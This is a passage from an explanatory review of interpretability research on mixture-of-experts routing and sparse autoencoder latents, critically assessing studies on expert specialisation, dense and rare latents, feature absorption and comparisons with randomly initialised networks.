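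Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which they grouped into four domains. Small committees appeared again, with 12 to 66 per cent of the weight, but most of their members were different. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists these committees, they have 28 members in total. Only eight of these also belong to the exam committee for the same layer, although that is more than the one or so expected by chance. A few experts therefore recur across very different text, but most committee members are prominent only for one kind of text or prompt.

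Committee membership also depends on the number of experts used per token. When the researchers reduced this number in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39 per cent of the original members remained. With four, 17 per cent remained.

The paper also reports Gini coefficients of 0.896 for OLMoE, 0.921 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.947 for Qwen3, and interprets the increase as a sign that a few experts dominate more when the pool is larger. But if the same k of m experts shared all the weight equally, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − k/m, which is 0.875, 0.906 and 0.938 for these models. Qwen3 has the highest value mainly because it picks eight experts from 128, whereas OLMoE picks eight from 64.

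Wang, Xu and colleagues also suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent. The committee clearly matters for answering these questions, but they acknowledge that they did not systematically compare it with random experts or with others that are used equally often.

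### What a linear router can do

The router's mathematics helps explain the last-token result. When a token reaches a layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers called its *hidden state*, h, which reflects both the token and its context. The router multiplies h by a matrix P, which has one row for each expert, to give each expert a score. It then uses these scores to pick k experts.

Because the router is linear, two tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick make this precise. Let Π be the projection onto the few directions that account for most of the size of the hidden states in a dataset. For any two tokens i and j,

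‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. On the right, ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ is the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, and ‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector in those directions. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the hidden states vary little along them. The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality.

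Two tokens with similar scores usually go to the same experts, but not always. If their scores are a distance δ apart, they are certain to go to the same experts when the first token's k-th highest score exceeds its next highest by more than √2 δ. When the gap is smaller, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap one expert for another.

The inequality does not work in reverse, because tokens with very different hidden states can still get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that, in all five models they tested, similar hidden states always had similar scores, while dissimilar ones had either similar or dissimilar scores. They call similarity of hidden states "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage in their abstract, but the inequality and these results support only the claim that it is sufficient.

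Under this account, experts can still divide by subject if the hidden states differ by subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of web text with 100 passages of mathematics and found that pairs from different datasets had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same one. Passages with less similar hidden states also tended to use less similar experts. This is enough to explain why reports on several models find different experts for different domains. Any linear router would produce this pattern if its rows were not all alike along the directions that separate the domains, whether or not the experts had learned different skills.

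The results were less clear within a single subject. The researchers took solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition, written by 60 different models, and recorded which experts each solution activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the selections, then measured the Jaccard similarity between sets. Solutions to the same problem by different models had a similarity of about 60 per cent. Solutions to different problems by the same model were about as similar, while repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model were much more similar. The writing model's habits therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did.

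The figure of 60 per cent is hard to judge by itself. If usage were almost even, each set would contain about 80 per cent of the experts, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of 67 per cent. If each set contained only half the experts, two random sets would have a similarity of 33 per cent. The comparison between conditions is more informative. It is evidence against the specific claim that a problem can be identified from the experts active on its solution, but it doesn't test whether mathematics and law use different experts, because every solution was about competition mathematics.

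Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that the experts a model uses to read a prompt can be poor predictors of those it uses to reply. The model Ling-mini had nearly identical expert usage when reading pairs of requests. When it replied, usage remained similar for some pairs but diverged sharply for others. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the model's prediction error on prompts by less than 10 per cent, but the removed experts mattered much more when the text included a reply.

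They attribute this to the later layers preparing the output and to gpt-oss-20b beginning its replies in much the same way whatever the prompt. ERNIE-4.5, a model without this reasoning format, did not show a comparable effect. This gives another reason to doubt that the Standing Committee serves all subjects, because at the end of a multiple-choice question the model has to produce the letter of an option, whether the question is about chemistry or law.

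A second proposition connects the geometry with load balancing. Suppose each hidden state in a batch is μ + ξ, where μ is common to the whole batch and ξ differs between tokens. If μ is strong enough, it would push every token towards the same experts. To balance the batch, the router has to make Pμ, the amount μ adds to each expert's score, nearly equal for all experts, so that μ doesn't affect the choice. In a batch of legal text, μ includes what the passages have in common, so balancing the batch would train the router to ignore the features that identify the subject.

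The proof covers a simplified loss and assumes small scores. In practice, gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, suppressed the shared direction, while Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one, did not. This comparison is weak support because the two models were also trained with different algorithms, and the hidden states in Trinity-Mini did not grow more alike with depth in the first place.

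### Experts as collections of small features

Features narrower than whole subjects may better describe what experts respond to. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. *Domain specialisation* means that each expert handles related features, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, while *superposed specialisation* means that each handles unrelated ones. One expert in their study responded to C++ preprocessor commands as well as herbs and spices.

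A linear router can produce such an expert. If the expert's row in P is the sum of one direction for preprocessor commands and another for spices, either feature raises the expert's score. Lasy and colleagues argue that training should favour such combinations, because features that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, just as features share directions in the toy models of superposition.

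They also argue that balancing over small batches pushes unrelated text into the same expert, and note that OLMoE's batches of four million tokens are a tiny fraction of its training data. But the effect depends on how varied each balanced batch is, not on its share of the training data. Each OLMoE batch holds about 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and Qiu and colleagues found that balancing over 128 sequences already gave most of the benefit of wider balancing. The argument therefore applies to OLMoE only if its developers balanced over smaller parts of each batch.

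Their main evidence, described earlier, is that an expert's 20 best latents fall into about 11 of some 50 topic clusters, compared with 16.6 by chance. They assume that an expert specialised by domain would occupy only one cluster, which is too strict. Anatomy and diseases could easily be separate clusters among 50, so even a purely medical expert might occupy three or four. Counting clusters also ignores how the latents are distributed among them. An expert with ten latents on one topic and one on each of ten others has a main subject, yet it occupies 11 clusters, the same number as an expert with nine pairs and two single latents, which has no main subject.

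Lasy and colleagues' method of assigning latents may also inflate the number of clusters per expert. To find what distinguishes each expert from the others, they let each latent belong to only one expert, usually the one whose selection it supported most. Suppose that 30 medical latents, all in one cluster, are the best predictors of two experts. If the experts could share latents, both could fill all 20 places from that cluster. Under the rule, each might get 15 medical latents and take its last five from other topics, which could raise its count to six clusters. Experts are likely to compete for latents in this way because gpt-oss-20b picks four experts for every token and OLMoE picks eight, so several experts must serve any given subject.

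The rule probably does not explain the whole count. The 32 experts in a layer of gpt-oss-20b need only 640 latents in total, out of a dictionary of 131,072, so a medical expert that lost some of its best latents would probably still have other medical ones available. Repeating the count with sharing allowed would show how much the rule affects it. For now, the result is good evidence that few experts have a single narrow topic, but weaker evidence that their topics are unrelated.

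Lasy and colleagues also repeated Mixtral's analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. They computed the lift for each expert on each part, and most values were close to or below 1. A few experts were strongly associated with one source, such as program code. Dedicated experts would produce mostly lifts near zero and a few very high ones, but there was no sign of this pattern.

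The experts respond to more than individual words. Lasy and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the router would choose an expert, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1. On gpt-oss-20b, classifiers using the token's identity scored 0.30, while those using SAE latents, which can reflect context, scored 0.73. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.56 and 0.74. A list of the words an expert is most often chosen for therefore misses much of what determines its use, especially in gpt-oss-20b.

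### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Each expert contains many neurons, and they need not all serve the same subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output in six models. For a given token, the size of a neuron's contribution is the product of the router's weight for its expert, p, the neuron's activation, a, and the length of its outgoing weight vector, w. They combined these over a sample of text:

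importance = √(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖w‖

They then selected the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code, chat and Chinese. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would share 6.25 per cent.

Since the formula includes the router's weight, some of this agreement comes from the two samples using the same experts. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much by keeping the number of selected neurons in each expert the same but choosing the neurons at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so different kinds of text also use different neurons within the same expert. Some of the contrasts are easy, however, because Chinese text differs from English medical text in language as well as subject.

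The format of the text also affected which neurons were most important. Multiple-choice questions and text for generation shared only 35 per cent of their most important neurons on average, even when they had similar content or were in the same language. Two samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 per cent. This supports the suspicion that the Standing Committee partly reflects the exam format.

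Experts with an unusually high proportion of one domain's neurons also received more of that domain's tokens. In OLMoE, these experts' combined share of selections was 13.5 percentage points higher on their own domain than on the others. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that different subjects had almost the same top experts in OLMoE. The two results are compatible because the first comes from all the tokens in a range of documents and the second from the last token of exam questions.

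The corresponding difference was 3.7 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 26 points in the later Qwen3. Between the two releases, Qwen's developers argued for balancing over larger batches, which may explain part of the increase, although the models also differ in other ways.

Most of these accounts agree that experts serve several subjects and that some prefer certain kinds of text. They disagree about how well people can understand these preferences. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think that explaining expert usage is at least as hard as explaining hidden states, which nobody yet knows how to do in general. Lasy and colleagues are more optimistic, because a language model could predict more accurately when each expert would run if it read their descriptions of experts rather than those from earlier methods. Its F1 score was only 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, so the descriptions leave much of the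 routing unexplained.

They also disagree about load balancing. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that pushing a router towards equal usage may waste training by working against a natural tendency to centralise. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues and by Falke and colleagues count against this, because their models improved when they balanced over more varied text while still keeping usage even. Wang, Xu and colleagues studied only finished models, so they have no comparable evidence about the effect of a different training rule.

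## What do the firing rates of sparse autoencoder latents show?

The SAE latents that Lasy and colleagues used to describe experts also have usage histograms. Most SAE papers include one, although the usual term for a latent's usage is its firing rate, frequency or density. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is too large to give each latent a bar, so the histogram groups latents into ranges of usage. The horizontal axis shows usage on a logarithmic scale, and the height of each bar is the number of latents in that range.

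Readers of the chart usually divide the latents into four groups. Dead latents never fire, so they don't appear on a logarithmic axis. Very rare latents form a hump or tail on the left, most of the rest fall in a broad middle range, and a few dense latents on the right fire on at least a tenth of all tokens.

The boundaries between categories such as dead and rare depend on the sample size and on the cutoff for counting a latent as on. A latent that is on for one token in ten million has a 37 per cent chance of never coming on in a sample of ten million tokens, so it may look dead in one paper and rare in another. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as on when it reaches 60 per cent of its maximum activation. One of their latents is on for 4 per cent of all occurrences of the amino acid tyrosine at that cutoff,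 and for 75 per cent when the cutoff is halved.

### Very rare and dead latents

In its 2023 study of a one-layer language model, Anthropic found that many histograms of latents' firing rates had two humps. In one SAE, some latents had rates around one in ten million and others around one in 100,000. The researchers' informal impression was that almost all the latents in the more common group were interpretable and almost none in the rarer group were. They named the rarer group the "ultralow density cluster". If rarity were a sign of a specific meaning, the rarer group should have been the more interpretable one.

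The humps overlapped in SAEs with many latents and a strong sparsity penalty. The researchers could still separate them by also using each latent's bias (a constant added before the ReLU) and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. They concluded that the ultralow cluster was probably an artefact of SAE training.

A replication, summarised in a comment published with Anthropic's paper, found that more than half of the latents had a usage below one in 10,000, and that nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. A single input activated 95 per cent of them. The hump therefore contained thousands of near-copies of one detector, and its height was a poor measure of the number of features. The replication's cutoff of one in 10,000 would also have included Anthropic's interpretable hump, so no fixed usage separates good latents from bad ones.

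Dead latents are a more familiar problem. A latent that is never on receives no gradient through the ReLU and so stays dead, much like the losing units in competitive learning. Anthropic dealt with this by *resampling*. At four points in training, the researchers looked for latents that had been off for the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They reset each one to point towards an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly, with small encoder weights so that it would come on only weakly at first. This lowered the training loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable.

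Resampling would rarely catch the ultralow latents, though, because a latent with a usage of one in ten million fires about ten times in 100 million vectors, which is enough to count as alive. Anthropic's *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* later reported that such latents took up most of the capacity in very wide SAEs. Many later SAEs add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. Such remedies put more latents to use, but a revived latent still needs the same tests of selectivity and coherence as any other.

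### Are dense latents a mistake?

Dense latents look like failures of a method designed to produce sparse ones, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from SAE training or from the language model. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and defined a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

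They trained an SAE on the activations of layer 25 and found the directions that its dense latents spanned. They then removed those directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned a fresh set, but it learned almost none. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents instead, and the SAE trained on those activations still learned many dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

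The control matched the number of latents but not the amount of variance removed, and dense latents probably account for much more variance. The experiment is still good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it does not show that the language model uses it.

The geometry of the latents helps explain their high usage. Most latents with a usage above 30 per cent had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with an *antipodality score*,

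sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) × sim(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

where e and d are the encoder and decoder vectors and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such pairs.) An SAE needs pairs like this because its latents can't be negative. To represent a quantity that varies on both sides of zero, it uses one latent for positive values and another for negative values. If the quantity is positive half the time and the cutoff is low, each latent will be on for about half of all tokens.

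Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Main test | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Context-binding | The topic or entity currently under discussion | Pushing activations along the latent's direction changes the continuation | Middle |
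| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Share of the encoder vector in those directions | Mainly last |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter | Last |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts whether the latent is on | Mainly early |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Alignment with that direction | Throughout |

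The nullspace latents provide the clearest evidence of function. They are hard to interpret from either the tokens that activate them or the tokens they promote. But removing some of their directions from the activations changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than doing the same for 50 randomly chosen latents. One pair seems to regulate the model's confidence. Before producing its output, the model rescales each activation vector to a standard length, so a large value in a direction with no direct effect on the output shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less certain. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed.

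Context-binding latents would fail most tests of coherence. One latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino in one text and on healthcare in another. Its opposite was active on the search for a buyer and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along each direction and had a language model judge whether the continuation resembled the passages that had activated the latent. The judge found 4 per cent of cases unclear when those passages came from the same text and 71 per cent when they came from other texts. The latent may mark whichever topic is current, although the researchers can't rule out a fixed but very abstract meaning.

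A latent can therefore be useful without being specialised. For example, position in a sentence matters for nearly every prediction, so it is useful for the network to track it constantly. But a latent's maximum possible lift falls as its usage rises, so high usage is still evidence against a narrow meaning.

The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, mostly in one model, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents are few but important. In layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet latents made up 20 per cent of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384. Since each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, an average of at least ten are active per token.

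### Why a low rate does not prove a specific meaning

A latent may be rare because its feature is rare in the dataset. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens in Anthropic's study, so a perfect detector of it would have a usage of 0.13 per cent. The evidence that Anthropic's Arabic latent is selective comes from the table of classes, in which Arabic accounted for 81 per cent of the tokens that switched the latent on, a lift of more than 600. That share rose from 25 per cent when the latent was barely on to 98 per cent when it was strongly on, but a usage count weights weak and strong activations equally.

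Some researchers explicitly use latents' firing rates to describe the data. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) choose training examples partly by how many rare latents they activate, weighting each latent by one divided by the number of examples that activate it. A latent that is active for a single image counts as much as 1,000 latents that are each active for 1,000 images. If the rarest latents are artefacts, as in Anthropic's ultralow cluster, this weighting will favour some images for no good reason.

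The training rule also keeps usage low. A TopK rule fixes mean usage in advance, as it does in a router, and a penalty on activation size pushes usage down. Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, nevertheless treat sparsity as a measure of specialisation. They trained SAEs on the activations of a model that detects faked photographs of faces, and proposed that if 95 per cent of latents are off for a typical image, the latents are "highly disentangled or focused". A stronger penalty would raise that percentage without making any latent more coherent. Their sample of 500 images is also too small to identify unused latents reliably, because a latent that is active on 0.5 per cent of images has an 8 per cent chance of being off for all 500.

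Anthropic tried forcing neurons in the language model itself to be sparse, even allowing only one to be on at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. A small example shows why. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, the one that responds to two features. SAEs are trained on a different loss, squared reconstruction error, so the example does not directly apply to them.

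Usage also falls when a larger dictionary divides a feature more finely. Sun and colleagues found one latent that promotes tokens beginning with "c" and has a usage of 14 per cent, and another that promotes tokens beginning with "cu" and has a usage of 0.6 per cent. The second latent's lower usage doesn't make it more meaningful. For continuous features, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares latents to place cells in the brain, each of which is active when an animal is in one small area. If latents divide up a continuous quantity in the same way, doubling their number could halve the usage of each one while the network still represents the same quantity.

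### Absorption

In *feature absorption*, a latent for a broad feature stops firing in cases that a narrower latent has taken over. Suppose a language model represents "begins with s" and the word "said" along perpendicular directions. The activation for "said" then contains both directions, each with strength 1.

An SAE could have one latent for each direction. Both would then be active for "said", and their activations would add up to 2. Alternatively, the "said" latent could point halfway between the two directions and reconstruct the activation by itself, with a value of √2 (about 1.41), while the "s" latent stayed off. The reconstruction is equally good, but the sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement because fewer latents are active and the total activation is smaller.

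Suppose that in 100,000 tokens of news text, 5,000 begin with "s" and 1,000 of those are "said".

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Usage of the "s" latent | 5% | 4% |
| Share of its tokens that begin with "s" | 100% | 100% |
| Share of "s" tokens that switch it on | 100% | 80% |
| Lift | 20 | 20 |

The purity and lift of the "s" latent remain perfect, and the gap shows up only in the share of "s" tokens that activate it. If latents for other common words also took over from the "s" latent, as the "said" latent did, it would fire even less often and might end up responding to assorted unusual words, even though the model represents the first letter of every word in the same way. Ablating the "s" latent would also understate how much the model relies on first letters, because the "said" latent would still supply that information.

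Anthropic found a possible real case of absorption. In a random sample, the main Arabic latent did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another latent specific to Arabic script activated in exactly those places. This would be absorption if the second latent's decoder vector includes the general direction for Arabic. If the two latents just divide Arabic text between them, it may only be a finer division of the kind described above.

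### Latents that come on together

One feature may be spread over several latents, so some researchers group latents by how often they fire together. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* for about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model and recorded which latents fired in each block of 256 tokens.

They tried five measures of association and got the best results with the *phi coefficient*, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. If a is the number of blocks in which both latents are on, b and c are the numbers in which only the first or only the second is on, and d is the number in which neither is on, then

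φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Two latents that are each on in 10 per cent of blocks, and together in 5 per cent, have a φ of 0.44. If they were independent, they would be on together in 1 per cent of blocks and φ would be 0. A difference in firing rates limits how high φ can be. If one latent is on in 10 per cent of blocks and another is on in 1 per cent, always alongside the first, φ is only 0.30.

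Li and colleagues then used *spectral clustering*, which treats the latents as a network linked by their associations and cuts it where the links are weakest. With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose cluster split into one for chat and parliamentary debate and another for scientific papers. They called these clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

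These groups could simply reflect the contents of the Pile. Code documents contain brackets, variable names and indentation, so latents for those things will share blocks whatever the model does with them. Clustering the words of the Pile by the documents they appear in would probably give similar groups. The long blocks strengthen this tendency, because a latent that is on for 1 per cent of tokens, scattered evenly, would be on in 92 per cent of blocks. Latents for common points of grammar therefore form groups much less easily than latents concentrated in certain kinds of document.

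The paper's main result is a link between the groups and the SAE's geometry. Li and colleagues clustered the latents again by the directions of their decoder vectors and measured the mutual information between the two clusterings. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. The mutual information was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled cluster labels, and the classifier's score was 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. These figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the link is, because with 16,000 latents even a weak link would be many standard deviations from zero.

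The link reflects more than the topics of the corpus, since the block counts don't depend on decoder directions. It was also weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. The corpus alone can't explain this difference, so it must come from the model's processing or from the two SAEs. But a single direction meaning "this is code" could account for much of the link if many code latents include a little of it. Repeating the clustering on code documents alone would test whether the groups reflect more than document type, and ablating a lobe would test whether the model depends on it more for code than for prose.

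### Training a second SAE on the same activations

An SAE starts from random weights, so a second SAE trained on the same activations can learn different latents. Jedryszek and Crook examined whether latents that recur are easier to interpret. They used SAEs with 2,048 latents trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. They matched each latent in one SAE to a latent in each of two others by comparing decoder directions. They defined a latent's *stability* as its average cosine similarity to its two matches.

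In the interpretability test, a language model was given four stretches of protein on which a latent was on, plus one intruder, and had to find the intruder. A latent passed if the language model succeeded at least half the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing.

Jedryszek and Crook found that whether stable latents were more interpretable than unstable ones depended on how they sampled latents by usage. They first compared the most and least stable latents after matching them on usage, and found no difference, because matching had placed both groups in a high-usage range where almost no latent was interpretable. A broader sample showed a correlation between stability and interpretability, but partly because latents for single amino acids were both stable and easy to recognise. They then restricted the sample to latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of usage. Nine of the 17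 stable latents were interpretable, compared with eight of the 124 unstable ones, which is about eight times the rate.

They say they chose this range after seeing where stability seemed to help, so the ratio is probably inflated. A separate test, which didn't use a language model as judge, compared latents across 21 layers with known protein annotations. The table shows how much more often stable latents matched an annotation than all latents in the same usage range did.

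| Usage percentile | Ranked within each layer | Ranked across all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20th to 60th | 1.72 times | 1.97 times |
| 60th to 80th | 1.44 to 1.47 times | 1.08 times |
| Top fifth | 0.97 to 1.02 times | 1.03 times |

Stability made no difference among the most common latents, and the point where the advantage ended depended on how usage was ranked. If a study samples latents without regard to usage, its average will therefore depend on its mix of common and rare latents.

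The intruder test also favoured latents that respond to a single amino acid. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder in 36.3 per cent of trials, compared with 34.3 per cent for the language model. Ranking latents by how consistently they responded to one amino acid identified interpretable ones better than ranking them by stability, and required only one SAE.

Agreement between SAEs was highest for the same simple features. Among the latents that best matched each known property, 56 per cent of those for amino acids recurred in both other SAEs, compared with 16 per cent for local structure and 15 per cent for biological function. Eighteen amino acids each had several latents that responded mainly to them. For each of these amino acids, the latent that fired on the largest share of its occurrences was stable, but only 29 of the other 78 latents were.

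Some latents that failed to recur still had a specific meaning. Four of these were active at zinc-binding sites 6 to 13 times as often as expected for the amino acids involved. Another was active at nine of the 23 instances of a three-part sequence found in certain enzymes, a rate 114 times its rate on the same amino acid in general. Jedryszek and Crook checked whether the other SAEs had spread these features over groups of latents that activate together, but the groups overlapped less than those for amino acids did. Each SAE has a fixed number of latents, so it may represent only some of the rare features, and which ones may depend on chance.

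Recurrence does not guarantee a meaning either. In the replication of Anthropic's work, the direction shared by the ultralow latents appeared again with other random seeds, but the researcher who found it could not interpret it. Two SAEs trained on the same activations depend on the same text and network, so their agreement rules out an accident of the SAE's starting weights but can't separate what the network learned from what was already in the text. SAEs trained on random networks provide direct evidence on that distinction.

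## Would a random or untrained network look the same?

Inputs have structure before any network processes them. Some words are far more common than others, and photographs of cars resemble each other more than they resemble photographs of cats. A layer with random weights preserves much of this structure, so its units can show uneven usage, selectivity and clusters without having learned anything.

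Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Within a class, each number varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 1, and the two lists of class averages are a distance of 20 apart. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers, using random weights scaled so that the list of weights has length 1. Within each class the sum also has a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between the two classes' average sums is typically 20/√100, or 2. If the first class has the higher average sum and the unit switches on whenever the sum is above that average, it is on for 50 per cent of the first class and 2.3 per cent of the other, which gives it a purity of 96 per cent. About a third of random units would have a gap at least this wide.

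This unit would pass checks with shuffled labels and held-out data, because those checks only rule out coincidence and its association with the class is real. To find out whether training produced the association, researchers have to look at an untrained network.

In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained a small network to tell cats from cars and used t-SNE to map the 16 numbers it computed for each test image. An image's nearest neighbour on the map had the same label 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for the same network before training. Chance is about 50 per cent for two equally common classes, so about 12 of the 28 points above chance were present before training. The book describes the untrained map as having no visible structure, so a difference of this size is easy to miss by eye. The figures are only illustrative, because they come from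 a single pair of maps in teaching notes largely written by an AI model.

### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

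- the ordinary trained model
- the model's saved weights from before training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model
- a control, in which the model was trained but each token's embedding was replaced by fresh noise every time the token occurred

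A language model described each of 100 latents per SAE, based on the latent's strongest activations. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control, a trained network given noise as input, stayed near 0.5. The randomised network given real text therefore scored much better than the control, which suggests that the score depends more on structure in the input than on what the network has learned. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic had also found a clear difference in its one-layer model.

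The latents in the random models mostly detected single tokens. One responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description was about people or entities with authority over something, which shows why the examples themselves need checking. Such a latent has perfect purity for its token, and its usage equals the token's frequency. An SAE full of them would therefore produce a usage histogram as skewed as the language's token frequencies.

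A random transformer can support these latents because a token's embedding is the same every time it occurs, even if that embedding is random. Heap and colleagues explain what happens next with a simplified model. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same sparse features remain, but their directions change. Toy experiments suggested that random networks with a ReLU may also make their outputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

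One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is zero for a latent that responds to only one token, such as "Stark". In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, but in randomised models it stayed low. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the control's latents had the highest entropy and were meaningless. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and a good interpretability score, which means that they responded to varied tokens in a way that a description could capture.

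Whether latents recur in a second SAE also seems to depend on whether the network was trained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could reach high interpretability scores, but they did not recur in an SAE trained from a different seed, whereas some latents from the trained GPT-2 did. This is some evidence that recurrence does not reflect only the text, which agreement between SAEs on one trained network could not show. But the random network's latents may have differed because each SAE detected a different selection of tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs had 16,384 latents, so this could have happened if most latents were token detectors.

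Some measures show a wider gap between trained and random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's own dimensions, without an SAE. Detection scores, for which chance is again 0.5, were between 0.60 and 0.68 in randomly initialised versions of three models and between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained versions. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. It counts a feature as discoverable if it scores at least 0.75. None of the 175 features reached that threshold in two of the random models, but 11 (6 per cent) did in the third, Mistral 7B, so a threshold that works for one architecture may not work for another.

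The choice of task matters too. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A knight fork depends on the whole position, so no detector of a single move could find it. Features like this test learning better than features visible in one token.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

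A comparison with a random language model tests whether the model learned something, but not whether training the SAE added anything to what random directions in a trained model would show. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of SAE training by fixing part of the SAE at its random starting values. Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents.

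In the *frozen encoder* version, a random projection determines which inputs activate each latent, and training sets only the cutoff and the decoder. In the *frozen decoder* version, the SAE learns when each latent should activate but must reconstruct the activations from fixed random directions. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, training can adjust these directions, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

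The table shows results for one SAE design with about 160 active latents per token. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a review's sentiment, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

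| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
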